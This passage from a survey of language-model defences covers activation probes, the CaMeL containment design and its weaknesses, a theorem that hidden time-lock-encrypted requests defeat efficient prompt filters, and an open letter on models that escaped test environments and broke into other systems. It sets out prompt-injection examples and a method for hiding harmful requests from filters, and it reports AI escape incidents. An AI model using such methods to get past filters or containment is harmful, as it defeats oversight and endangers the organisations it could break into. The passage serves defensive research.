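Kramár and colleagues also chose a probe design without relying on an explanation of why it worked. They had an automated system, AlphaEvolve, write and score about 2,500 designs. The search closed about half the gap between the starting design's error and the lowest possible error. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and other ideas that the researchers found hard to understand.

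Anthropic's probe and text classifier learned from the same kind of data, but their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, so combining them helped. The probe evidently uses signals that the text classifiers miss. Nobody has identified those signals, so nobody knows how easily an attacker could change them.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A filter or probe has to recognise an attack to stop it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is designed to limit the damage when a prompt injection manipulates the model.

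*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises a design that uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but cannot use tools. It returns pieces of data, such as a name or a date, to an ordinary program called the interpreter. The interpreter carries out the plan and labels every piece of data with its origin. It checks these labels against a security policy before each use of a tool.

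Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the client named in an email, and an attacker has put a different address in that email. The quarantined model may well return the attacker's address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email, and it blocks the message if the policy forbids sending contracts to such addresses. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the language model as a black box, so the protection doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals.

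The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and kept task performance comparable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of them with its policies on and about twice as many with the policies off, but some injections then succeeded. The paper's own system matched the higher figure and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. These results cover one group of tasks and come from a team with a competing design, so they don't contradict the broader claim, but they show that strict policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks completed.

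CaMeL's protection is limited by the quality of its policies and interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL restarts a failed plan outside the part of the program that checks labels, so unlabelled information from untrusted data can influence the next attempt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that plans are written in a form of Python, which makes it difficult to prove where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that the policies check one step at a time, so they have no natural way to require, for instance, that the assistant eventually confirms or cancels every booking it starts.

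CaMeL also does not prevent some harms that occur without tool misuse. For example, a web page could cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which the user may believe. The design treats the user as trusted, so it offers little protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm lies in the text of the answer.

### A model that no outside filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient prompt filter can work. In the theorem, developers may train the filter by querying the model, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations. It must accept ordinary prompts, of which there are many, and run much faster than the model. The speed requirement is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would take as much compute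 to run, and somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of work to solve, and using more computers in parallel does not help. The standard one asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. The solver has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and has a shortcut. Take $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Ten squarings give 16 in the end. The maker instead computes $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, divides the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 20, keeps the remainder 4, and gets $2^4 = 16$ at once. With very large primes and a very large $t$, the difference becomes enormous.

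In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random numbers. Any program that generates ordinary prompts needs random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker supplies this string instead and gets a prompt that reads like any other. The model in the theorem recovers the string from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for $t$ squarings cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it has to accept it, because it may not reject ordinary prompts.

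Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, since it takes extra steps to decode hidden requests. But they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite a theft of more than 60 million dollars from an Ethereum contract in 2016. This is a reasonable warning, but the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that any model in use is one of them. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, goes further than the proof, and how well a filter protects a particular model still has to be tested.

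They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. If experts can tell that an answer is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, the theorem does not rule out a good filter. Anthropic's classifiers check answers of that kind, so the theorem largely does not apply to them.

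The theorem for prompts also leaves room for defences that use the model's internals. By the time the model acts on the hidden request, it has solved the puzzle and decrypted the text, so a probe on its activations would not have to repeat that work, though it might still fail to recognise the request. Access to internals does not guarantee detection: Goldwasser, an author of this paper, had helped to show that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the weights of a simple network. The theorem does not apply to containment like CaMeL's, which does not try to tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

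### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Containment has become more urgent since AI developers disclosed that their models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responds to these incidents. Its 420 signatories include Battista Biggio, who helped start the study of evasion attacks, and Giovanni Apruzzese, who had argued that real attackers rarely need gradients.

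The letter's signatories accept that the incidents may show either that developers need to make models behave more predictably or that they neglected ordinary computer security, and they want work on both. They argue that the range of actions permitted to any model connected to the internet should depend on how well people can predict that those actions will not cause a security failure. They consider this ability limited, so they ask for tight restrictions now. The letter offers expert judgement and no new measurements, but it fits the evidence from filters and probes, which reduce the number of successful attacks without making a model's behaviour predictable.

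For now, the signatories recommend that anyone developing, testing or running a model capable of cyberattacks keep it disconnected from the internet by default. A disconnected model can't do much of the work people want from an agent, and the signatories accept that other arrangements will be necessary. They propose an international body to set standards for containment that permits more access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and eventually publish them.
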